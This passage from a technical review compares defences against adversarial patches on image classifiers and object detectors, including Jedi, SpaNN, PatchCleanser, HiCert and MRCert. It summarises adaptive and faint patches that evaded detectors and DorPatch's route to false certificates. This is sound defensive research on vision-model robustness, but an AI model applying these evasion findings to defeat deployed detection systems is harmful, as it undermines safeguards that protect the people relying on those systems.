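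They conclude that Jedi handles naturalistic patches about as well as ordinary ones, with a recovery rate of up to 76%, and that LGS, an older defence, does much worse. The localisation rates on INRIA, 38.80% for Jedi and 73.11% for LGS, suggest the opposite. The results table labels the INRIA patches as naturalistic, but the description of the experiment lists an ordinary patch.

LGS could have recovered fewer predictions than Jedi despite locating more patches, because it smooths a patch instead of replacing it. Zheng and colleagues note that smoothing does not eliminate most current patches, because attackers already optimise them to be smooth.

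*DisPatch* tests a defence based on a diffusion model and includes an independent test of Jedi. The table shows mean average precision for detecting people in the INRIA dataset, with an ordinary patch (AdvPatch) and a naturalistic one. The last column, calculated from the other figures and the precision on clean images, gives the share of the lost precision that Jedi restored.

| Object detector | Patch | No defence | With Jedi | Share of loss restored |
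|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | Ordinary | 49.8% | 75.0% | 61% |
| YOLOv3 | Naturalistic | 70.7% | 76.0% | 26% |
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 51.0% | 84.2% | 73% |
| Faster R-CNN | Naturalistic | 71.3% | 77.7% | 26% |
| DETR | Ordinary | 65.6% | 85.7% | 70% |
| DETR | Naturalistic | 87.7% | 90.4% | 40% |

Jedi recovered a much smaller share of the lost performance against naturalistic patches than against ordinary ones. But naturalistic patches do less damage to begin with, so they are not always the better choice for an attacker. With Jedi in place, the naturalistic patch did more damage than the ordinary one on Faster R-CNN but slightly less on the other two models.

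Zheng and colleagues found a more extreme case in their benchmark. Without a defence, average precision was 33.89% under AdvPatch and 73.48% under GNAP, a naturalistic patch that looks like a dog. *Segment and Complete*, which uses a network trained to outline patches, raised the first figure to 52.37% but left the second at 73.47%. The defence missed the GNAP patch almost completely, but the object detectors still did better with it than with the partly removed AdvPatch.

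Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between naturalistic and ordinary patches, although other researchers had suggested that naturalistic patches are hard to detect because their fine detail resembles that of their surroundings. Most ordinary patches were similar to one another on a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, while naturalistic ones were further from them. A network trained to find ordinary patches may therefore miss naturalistic ones.

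### Putting more weight on evasion

An attacker can optimise a patch to both fool the model and evade the detector by adding an evasion term to the attack's objective. The weight on that term determines how much attack strength the attacker gives up for evasion.

*DisPatch* tests its defence against patches built to escape it. The defence regenerates the whole image and replaces the areas that change most, so the adaptive attack also optimises the patch to change little when the diffusion model regenerates it. The table shows YOLOv3's mean average precision on INRIA, where a higher figure means a weaker attack. On clean images with no defence, it was 91.0%.

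| Weight on evasion | Ordinary patch, no defence | Ordinary patch, DisPatch | Naturalistic patch, no defence | Naturalistic patch, DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8% | 90.3% | 70.7% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 76.1% | 90.8% | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 90.8% | 80.8% | 86.4% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 90.4% | 82.6% | 86.8% |

The patches partly evaded the detector. In the published examples, the defence flagged fewer areas as the weight increased. But the patches also became less effective, and at a weight of 5 they did little harm even without a defence.

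None of the adaptive patches did more damage to the defended model than the ordinary and naturalistic patches they started from. The attacker could have used those patches unchanged, so the result is partly a sign that this adaptive attack was weak.

The designers found that the two goals required opposing changes to the patch throughout almost all of its training. Neither goal's value had stabilized after 5,000 steps. This conflict explains why the method failed, but a different measure of evasion might conflict less with the attack. The designers did not test any weights between 0 and 0.5, although the ordinary patch had already lost most of its strength at 0.5.

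Giving a small weight to raising prediction entropy can sometimes strengthen an attack. Ma and colleagues tested an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 against a defence that assumes attacked images have low prediction entropy. The attack, which was not a patch, tried to raise entropy while causing errors. It became more effective as they increased the weight on entropy, then less effective beyond a certain point. They explain that the changes that raise entropy at first also help to cause errors, but the two goals diverge once entropy dominates.

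Other detectors based on prediction entropy or similar measures have not been tested in a comparable way by their designers. Li and colleagues tested Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy on ten existing attacks, none of which was designed to keep that score low. Maag and Fischer assumed that the attacker would not target their detector.

### A patch that evaded two detectors

Designers may miss weaknesses in their own defences, so tests by other researchers are valuable. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) ran one such test almost incidentally in *SpaNN*, when they tried to break their own detector and also tested the resulting patches on other defences.

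Like the detection stage of Saliuitl, SpaNN examines the strongest responses in an early layer of the model at 20 thresholds. The idea is that an attacker can tune a patch to one threshold more easily than to all 20.

For the adaptive test, Byrd Victorica and colleagues optimised patches to hide people from the object detector YOLOv2 while keeping SpaNN's score low. They gave evasion six different weights, from 0.0001 to 0.95, and made five patches at each weight. As the weight increased, the patches lost effectiveness faster than SpaNN lost the ability to detect them.

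The same patches also evaded Jedi and Themis, a defence that looks for dense activity inside the model. Both defences detected far fewer patches than their original papers reported for adaptive attacks, even though these patches targeted neither defence. NAPGuard, which uses a trained patch finder, was unaffected at most weights but missed many patches at a weight of 0.95.

This result may be weaker evidence against Jedi than it looks because of how the test used Jedi. Jedi normally repairs images without raising an alarm. To compare it with SpaNN, Byrd Victorica and colleagues added a rule that raises an alarm only if masking the suspected patch changes the model's output. If a patch has no effect on the output, masking it usually has none either, so Jedi raises no alarm even when it has located the patch perfectly.

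The results for ordinary patches confirm this. The table shows detection accuracy for images with a single patch, separating patches that fooled the model from those that did not. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Dataset | SpaNN, patch works | SpaNN, patch fails | Jedi, patch works | Jedi, patch fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 90.2% | 92.1% | 68.9% | 50.9% |
| Pascal VOC 2007 | 86.1% | 84.8% | 65.2% | 53.1% |
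| ImageNet | 96.7% | 96.4% | 89.1% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 90.2% | 50.3% |

The adaptive test counted working and failing patches together, so the detection rate can fall even if Jedi catches working patches just as often. Suppose Jedi detects 60% of the patches that work and 5% of those that fail. If an ordinary patch works on 80% of images, the overall detection rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5%, or 49%. If an adaptive patch works on only 20%, the rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5%, or 16%. The share of images with a working, undetected patch also falls, from 32% to 8%.

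Jedi's lower detection rate may therefore be partly or entirely due to the patches becoming weaker. Byrd Victorica and colleagues make a similar point about another defence, ObjectSeeker, whose detection rate also depended on how effective the attack was. Finding out whether the patches evaded Jedi would require knowing how many worked without raising an alarm.

### The benchmark's adaptive attacks

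The benchmark that Zheng and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025 also includes adaptive attacks. It scores each defence by how well an object detector finds people after the defence has run. In these tests, PAD was largely unaffected, Jedi was relatively robust, and *Segment and Complete* was easy to bypass.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that Jedi holds up because it targets a property that most patches share. Lowering a patch's entropy also weakens the attack, as Tarchoun and colleagues had found. The benchmark's result is only partly independent confirmation, because for Jedi and four other defences, including *Segment and Complete*, it copied the adaptive attack from the defence's original paper, according to its supplementary material. It therefore repeated Tarchoun and colleagues' method on another task, including any weaknesses in that method.

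PAD's designers had not published an adaptive attack, so Zheng and colleagues made one. They could not compute gradients through the Segment Anything Model, which PAD uses to outline suspicious regions, so they optimised the patch to resemble its surroundings. They attribute PAD's resistance partly to the difficulty of computing these gradients.

PAD may be robust, but an attack that failed because it lacked good gradients is only weak evidence of that. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that attackers can often break defences that merely make gradients hard to compute.

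The benchmark also found that DIFFender, which repairs images with a diffusion model, resisted adaptive attacks better than NutNet, probably because its output varies randomly between runs. LGS was easier to bypass because an attacker only had to make the patch smoother.

### Why the results for Jedi differ

Byrd Victorica and colleagues found that adaptive patches greatly reduced Jedi's detection rate, but Zheng and colleagues found Jedi relatively robust. Both studies used the same task, but nearly everything else about them was different.

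| | Byrd Victorica and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Detecting people in INRIA | Detecting people in INRIA and MS COCO |
| Patch | Optimised to evade SpaNN | Copy of the low-entropy attack from Jedi's designers |
| How the study used Jedi | Alarm if masking changed the output | Removal of the suspected patch |
| Score | Share of all patched images that raised an alarm | Average precision after the defence |

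The difference in scoring could by itself explain the disagreement. If a patch no longer hides anyone, Jedi raises no alarm, and the first study counts that as a miss. The second study counts the same patch as a success for the defence, because the object detector finds the person.

Average precision is closer to what a user cares about, but it also mixes several effects. It can stay high because Jedi removed the patch or because the patch was weak. Jedi also lowers the score by itself, from 92.70% to 87.86% on clean images in the benchmark, so even a patch with no effect would leave the score below the undefended model's.

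The patches may also have differed in how they evaded Jedi. Byrd Victorica and colleagues did not limit their patches' entropy, so those patches might have stayed more effective than the low-entropy ones. Running both sets of patches through the same version of Jedi, and counting only images where the patch works without a defence, would distinguish between these explanations.

A third result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who optimised patches against Jedi combined with object detectors trained on attacked images, and measured average precision on the INRIA dataset. The table gives the results for two patches, AdvPatch and AdvTshirt. AdvTshirt covers more of the body.

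| Object detector | Patch | No added defence | With Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | AdvPatch | 55.46% | 72.04% |
| Faster R-CNN | AdvTshirt | 9.59% | 30.17% |
| FCOS | AdvPatch | 30.54% | 37.20% |
| FCOS | AdvTshirt | 7.17% | 18.16% |

Jedi helped in every case, but AdvTshirt still did severe damage. Zhang and colleagues did not specifically try to lower the patches' entropy, so an attacker who tried to might do better or worse. They were also promoting ASD, which did much better than Jedi in the same tests.

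### Faint patches that follow the image

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, made patches that people would find hard to see, without designing the attack against any particular defence. The attack starts from the pixels already in the photograph, rather than from noise or a uniform square, and changes them in ways that keep their basic colour. It favours places that matter to the classifier but have enough texture to hide the changes.

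In a test, 28 participants picked out these patches in 4.2% of cases, compared with 94.5% for patches from a simpler method that limited the change to each pixel.

Dutta and Zhang then ran the patched photographs through six defences. Each patch covered 14% of the image and was designed to make ResNet-50 classify it as a toaster. The table gives the attack success rate against each defence for the faint patches and for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method.

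| Defence | Main signal or method | Brown and colleagues' patch | Faint patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | Image entropy | 46.8% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | Influence on the predicted label | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| *Segment and Complete* | Trained patch finder | 2.7% | 100% |
| Digital Watermarking | Influence on the predicted label | 1.4% | 89.8% |
| DIFFender | Diffusion model guided by text | 35.5% | 99.8% |
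| DiffPAD | Diffusion model | 33.2% | 98.6% |

Here, a patch succeeded if the classifier still reported a toaster after the defence had processed the image. These patches therefore both got past the defence and fooled the model, which is the strongest evidence of evasion in any of these tests.

The faint patches defeated defences based on different signals. Jujutsu, for example, pastes the suspected region into other photographs and checks whether they get the same label. Dutta and Zhang optimised each faint patch for one photograph, so it may have no effect in others and therefore pass the check. In about 54% of the ResNet-50 images, the area with the strongest influence on the label lay outside the patch, so Jujutsu would often have examined the wrong place.

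Jedi did best of the six against the faint patches, though it still failed on more than three-quarters of the images. The attack prefers textured areas, which tend to have high image entropy even before the attacker changes them, so Jedi may sometimes have repainted a patched area because of its natural texture. Dutta and Zhang did not measure entropy, so this explanation is a guess.

They made all the patches in advance, using only the classifier. An attacker who also optimised against Jedi might do better still.

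A detector based on prediction entropy could have an advantage here. The attack stops once the toaster label reaches 90%, when the entropy is between 0.47 and 1.47 bits. That would be higher than the entropy of clean photographs that the classifier labels very confidently, though not higher than that of ambiguous ones. But the attacker could continue the optimisation to a higher confidence.

### When evasion succeeded

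Evasion worked best when the attacker could tailor the patch to a single digital photograph, because the patch could then be made to resemble the pixels around it, while a universal patch can't match every background. Dutta and Zhang's attack on Swin Transformer Base, a vision transformer, took about 19 seconds per image on a powerful graphics processor. The attacker also needed access to the image before the classifier processed it. These requirements are realistic for an uploaded file but much less so for a live camera.

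Patch size also affected the success rate. On that model, with no defence, the faint patches succeeded on 72.2% of images when they covered 2% of the image, at least 90.7% when they covered 4% or more, and 99.4% when they covered 14%. Smaller patches were also easier to see, because the attack had to concentrate its changes in less space.

In a test with five photographs of each of five objects, printed versions fooled classifiers in 70% of cases. These patches started from the image of a sticker instead of the background, and they only had to cause some error, not a particular one. Dutta and Zhang did not test them against any defence, so the evidence that faint patches evade detection still comes only from digital images.

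Adversarial textures covering whole garments also got past Jedi. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN's average precision was almost the same with Jedi (28.59%) as without it (29.08%). For FCOS, another object detector, it was lower with Jedi (21.52%) than without it (30.07%). The attacker had optimised the texture separately for each combination of detector and defence, which may explain some of the drop. A texture spread over a whole garment also lacks the compact outline that Jedi's autoencoder is trained to complete.

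In the benchmark, a large rectangular cloak pattern left average precision at 4.17% with *Segment and Complete* in place, even though nobody had designed the pattern to evade that defence. When Zheng and colleagues retrained the defence on a wider range of patches that still excluded the cloak, precision rose to 71.29%, so the original failure came largely from a narrow set of training examples. An attacker who knows which patches a defence was trained on can look for a pattern unlike any of them.

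## Proofs that masking defeats every patch of a given size

Dutta and Zhang's faint patches got past six defences, each of which relied on recognising some property of a patch or its effects. A defence can avoid this weakness by covering every place where a patch could be, one place at a time. Whatever the patch looks like, at least one of the covered images contains none of it, so the classifier's answer for that image is the same as if there had never been a patch. Some defences use this fact to prove that no patch up to a given size can succeed on a particular image, and such a proof is called a certificate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have a certificate.

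### A worked example with handwritten digits

*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels. A grey 7-by-7 block moves across the image one pixel at a time. It has 22 positions in each direction, so there are 484 predictions in a 22-by-22 grid.

The block is two pixels wider and taller than the patch. If the top-left pixel of the patch is in row 10 and column 10, the block hides the whole patch when its own top-left pixel is in rows 8 to 10 and columns 8 to 10. These nine positions form a 3-by-3 square in the grid. The attacker cannot affect the predictions made at these positions but may influence the other 475.

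In the simplest version, the defence examines all 400 of the 3-by-3 squares in the grid. A square votes for a label if all nine of its predictions agree on it, and otherwise abstains. The defence outputs the label if all the votes agree, and raises an alarm if they differ.

Suppose the digit is a 7, and the classifier outputs "7" at all nine mask positions that hide the patch. The square formed by these positions votes for "7" no matter what the patch contains. If the attacker makes another square vote for "2", the conflict raises an alarm. If no square votes for another label, the output is "7". The attacker therefore cannot get a wrong answer without raising an alarm.

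The argument depends on the classifier being right on all nine images in which the block hides the patch. Since the attacker chooses where to put the patch, a certificate requires every square to vote for the right label on the clean image. If one square abstains, the attacker might put the patch there and, under the proof's cautious assumption, would then control every other prediction. McCoyd and colleagues trained their classifiers on partly covered images to meet this requirement, and found the defence extremely ineffective without that training.

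The published proof does not hold for patches near the edge of the image. A block that stays inside the image can cover a corner patch from only one position, so the attacker can influence part of every 3-by-3 square of predictions. Letting the block extend two pixels past each edge would close this gap but increase the number of predictions from 484 to 676.

### The confidence threshold

A single odd prediction can make a square abstain, so the full version of Minority Reports is less strict. For each label, it drops the lowest of the square's nine probabilities and averages the other eight. The square votes for the label if the average reaches a threshold, such as 90%.

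Raising the threshold makes more squares abstain, which reduces false alarms on clean images but also leaves fewer images with a certificate. The table gives McCoyd and colleagues' results at three settings for each dataset. A false alarm counts as an error in clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Setting | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Most certificates | 95.1% | 94.9% |
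| MNIST | Intermediate | 99.0% | 75.8% |
| MNIST | Fewest false alarms | 99.4% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Most certificates | 78.8% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Intermediate | 90.6% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fewest false alarms | 92.4% | 43.8% |

An earlier method, interval bound propagation, calculates limits on how far any patch could change each value inside the network. It certified 30.3% of CIFAR-10 images, with a clean accuracy of only 47.8%.

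The confidence threshold resembles an entropy threshold, because a prediction with 90% on one of ten labels has an entropy of at most 0.79 bits. But entropy does not depend on which label has the 90%, while Minority Reports raises an alarm when confident predictions have different labels.

### PatchCleanser's two rounds

An attacker can still disable Minority Reports by triggering its alarm every time. PatchCleanser, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, always returns a label instead. It also uses far fewer covering positions. For an image with side $n$, a patch with side $p$ and $k$ masks in each direction, the spacing $s$ and mask size $m$ are

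$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n-p+1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1 ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-by-32 patch covers about 2% of a 224-by-224 image. With six masks in each direction, the spacing is 33 pixels and each mask is 64 by 64. At least one of the 36 masks then hides the whole patch, wherever it is.

The defence works as follows:

1. Apply each mask separately and classify the 36 masked images. If all the labels agree, output that label.
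2. Otherwise, note the most common label and every mask that gives a different one.
3. Keep one of those dissenting masks in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second mask. If all 36 new predictions match the dissenting label, output it.
4. If they don't, discard that dissenting label and try the next dissenting mask.
5. If no dissenting label passes, output the most common label from the first round.

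The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. Suppose this holds for a photograph of a banana, and an attacker adds a toaster patch. One of the masks hides the patch, and with that mask the classifier labels the image "banana".

If "toaster" is the most common label, the mask that hides the patch produces a different label, "banana". Adding a second mask leaves a clean photograph with two masks on it, so all 36 predictions are "banana" and this label passes the check. If "banana" is the most common label, the defense returns it unless a wrong minority label passes the check first.

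No wrong label can pass in either case. When the defence tests a wrong label, one of the second masks hides the patch, and the network then predicts "banana". That prediction disagrees with the wrong label, so the defence discards it. The proof assumes nothing about the patch's colours, entropy or effect on the network.

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser had a clean accuracy of 83.8% on ImageNet, compared with 84.8% for the same model undefended. Its certified accuracy was 60.4% for patches covering 2% of the pixels. A later version of the paper gives 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy. The best earlier certified defence in the comparison had 54.6% clean accuracy and 26.0% certified accuracy.

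Certification was much easier with fewer classes. Certified accuracy was 96.4% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Telling a thousand classes apart often depends on small details that two masks can hide.

A clean image usually needs 36 runs of the classifier, and each mask whose prediction differs from the majority adds up to 36 more, for a maximum of 1,296. Xiang and colleagues measured an average of 0.67 seconds per image. A faster setting with fewer, larger masks took 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 41.6%. According to *PatchCURE* (2023), strong certified defences typically need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model.

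### PatchCleanser compared with Jedi

Jedi's accuracy under attack depends on the patches used to test it, while PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is a lower limit on its accuracy against any patch that meets its assumptions. On ImageNet, Tarchoun and colleagues measured 64.34% accuracy under attack with Jedi, or 87% of the 74.10% their classifier scored before the attack. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 60.4% is 71% of its classifier's original accuracy.

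It is unclear whether Jedi or PatchCleanser is faster. Fu and colleagues measured 0.32 seconds per image for Jedi, about half of PatchCleanser's 0.67 seconds, but on slightly larger images and in a separate test. Jedi took two seconds or more in tests by Zheng and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, which would make it the slower of the two.

### A single round without a complete proof

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the second round. Their defence arranges the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide any given patch, with $k = 6$ in the main tests. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs the most common label.

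They report 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet for patches covering 2% of the pixels. The certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's later figure. But their four theorems concern only when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are needed for full coverage, and none proves that the returned label is correct.

The rule can fail when a mask that hides most of the patch, but not all of it, also restores the correct label. Suppose six masks hide a toaster patch completely and give "banana", a seventh hides most of it and also gives "banana", and all the others give "toaster". "Banana" appears seven times instead of six, so the special rule doesn't apply, and the defence outputs the most common label, "toaster". This case is plausible because masks that hide most of a patch may well restore the correct label. The 75.5% is therefore not a proven lower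 limit on accuracy under attack.

The saving in computation is also doubtful, because Lyu and colleagues' formula requires many more masks than PatchCleanser does. Their number of predictions grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with its square. But with a 32-by-32 patch, 48-by-48 masks and sixfold coverage, the formula gives 42 × 28, or 1,176 masks. That many predictions is close to PatchCleanser's worst case and about 33 times its usual number on a clean image.

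### Proofs of detection

A defence that only has to raise an alarm can certify more images than one that must recover the correct label. The standard rule is to warn if any masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one. The defence certifies a clean image if the classifier labels every masked version correctly. If a patch then changes the label of the unmasked image, the mask that covers the patch still gives the correct label, and the mismatch triggers the warning. This proof only requires correct labels with one mask at a time, whereas PatchCleanser's requires them with pairs of masks.

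*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to images that the classifier mislabels under some masks. Its defence, HiCert, certifies such an image if every wrong label has confidence below a threshold. HiCert warns if a masked image gets a different label from the unmasked one, or the same label with confidence below the threshold.

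This works because one of the masks hides the patch. The image under that mask is identical to the clean photograph under the same mask, so the attacker cannot change its predicted label or confidence. If the label is correct, it conflicts with the attacker's wrong label and triggers a warning. If the label is wrong, its confidence is below the threshold, which triggers a warning even if the label matches the attacker's.

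The guarantee comes with many false alarms. The table gives results on ImageNet with 32-by-32 patches and a classifier that is 82.5% accurate on clean images. The last column is the share of all images that are correctly labelled, certified and free of warnings when clean.

| Rule | Certified accuracy | Correctly labelled clean images with a warning | Certified, correct and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
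| Standard rule | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies nearly every image that the classifier labels correctly, but it also warns about almost half of them when there is no patch. That false alarm rate might be acceptable at a checkpoint where a person can look again, but it would hardly be acceptable in a car. HiCert used 36 masks and took 0.16 seconds per image.

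On ImageNet with 32-by-32 patches, Zhou and colleagues could successfully attack almost all the images that the standard detection rule failed to certify. McCoyd and colleagues suspected that many uncertified images are safe, but this result suggests otherwise for the standard rule.

### Certificates for images that may already have a patch

PatchCleanser's certification requires a clean test image with a known label. A deployed system has neither, so its operator knows roughly what fraction of images the guarantee covers but not whether it covers a particular image.

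Replacing the true label with the classifier's own prediction doesn't solve this. An image would be certified only if it kept its unmasked label under every pair of masks. If a patch has fooled the classifier on a certifiable photograph, the patched image always fails this test, because hiding the patch restores the original label. PatchCleanser can recover the correct label for such an image but cannot certify it.

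*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) certifies some of these images by applying up to four masks at once. The proof uses the fact that removing a patch changes only a patch-sized region. If no change of that size to the incoming image can alter the defence's output, then restoring the original pixels cannot alter it either, so the output must be the same as for the clean photograph.

MRCert first checks whether every pair of masks leaves the classifier's label unchanged. If not, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same when any two more are added, which suggests that this mask has hidden a patch. It certifies the result if the label also stays the same when any three are added. A clean photograph is "round-trip certified" if the classifier is right under every combination of four masks. Every version of that photograph with one patch of the assumed size then gets the correct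 label and a certificate.

Most ImageNet photographs do not meet this condition. The round-trip certified accuracy was 38.7% for 16-by-16 patches and 15.6% for 32-by-32 patches, with a clean accuracy of 81.3%. In a test with real attacks on 500 images, MRCert correctly labelled and certified 35.1% of the images that fooled the classifier at the smaller patch size and 24.8% at the larger. PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, certified none. But PatchCURE was more accurate at the larger size, returning the correct label for 62.2% of the patched images, compared with 49.0% for MRCert.

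Running the certification on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. MRCert can also certify a wrong label if the classifier mislabels the clean photograph.

### What the proofs assume

All these guarantees depend on a maximum patch size, which the defender has to choose in advance. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* calls this requirement impractical, since the defender doesn't know what size a real attacker will use. To be safe, a defender can plan for a large patch, but larger masks hide more of the object. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell to 43.7% for 64-by-64 patches and 18.6% for 112-by-112 patches, which cover a quarter of the image.

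Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Xiang and colleagues tested seven rectangles of about 1,000 pixels each, from long thin strips to a square. When the attacker could use only one known shape, certified accuracy was between 57.5% and 62.4%. When the attacker could choose any of the seven, it fell to 47.2%. Certified accuracy was 61.0% against one patch covering 2% of the image, but 43.8% against two patches covering 1% each. The tests with a choice of shapes and with two patches used only 500 images.

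*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that falls outside these assumptions. It spreads its changes over separate areas of the image, so no single mask of the expected size hides them all, and it keeps working when a mask hides some of them. The classifier can then give every masked image the same wrong label. PatchCleanser treats this agreement as a sign that the image is safe, and can even certify the wrong label.

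This doesn't contradict PatchCleanser's proof, which covers only patches that one mask can hide. But a false certificate may do more harm than an ordinary error if people trust certified answers without checking them. Scattered stickers alone are not enough to defeat PatchCleanser. According to He and colleagues, an earlier attack that used them failed because the masks disrupted it.

A defender could cover several areas with several masks at once, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 36 masks, there are 666 ways to choose one or two and 7,806 ways to choose up to three. The classifier also has to recognise the object with much more of it hidden.

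### Why an entropy threshold has no such guarantee

When a detector measures the prediction entropy of an uncovered image, the patch is part of the classifier's input, so the attacker can influence both the label and the entropy. To prove that the detector works, a defender would have to show that no patch can produce a wrong label with a normal entropy. This would require bounds on the network's output for every possible patch. Interval bound propagation computes such bounds, but Xiang and colleagues describe it as practical only for small models and low-resolution images.

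Averaging the entropy over many positions of a covering block, as Li and colleagues do, doesn't give a guarantee either. In the handwritten-digit example, the attacker cannot affect nine of the 484 predictions. Each has at most 3.32 bits of entropy, so together they can add no more than about 0.06 bits to the average. If the attacker made the other 475 predictions completely confident, as the proofs have to allow, the average would stay below Li and colleagues' default threshold of 0.1 bits.

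Entropy could still be part of a certified defence if the defender measured it on a masked image in which the mask hides the whole patch. In HiCert, for example, a defender could replace "confidence below a threshold" with "entropy above a threshold" in both the certification rule and the warning rule. The proof would still hold, because the attacker cannot change the entropy of that masked image. The defence would probably still raise many false alarms, because it would warn about any clean photograph that becomes ambiguous under even one mask.
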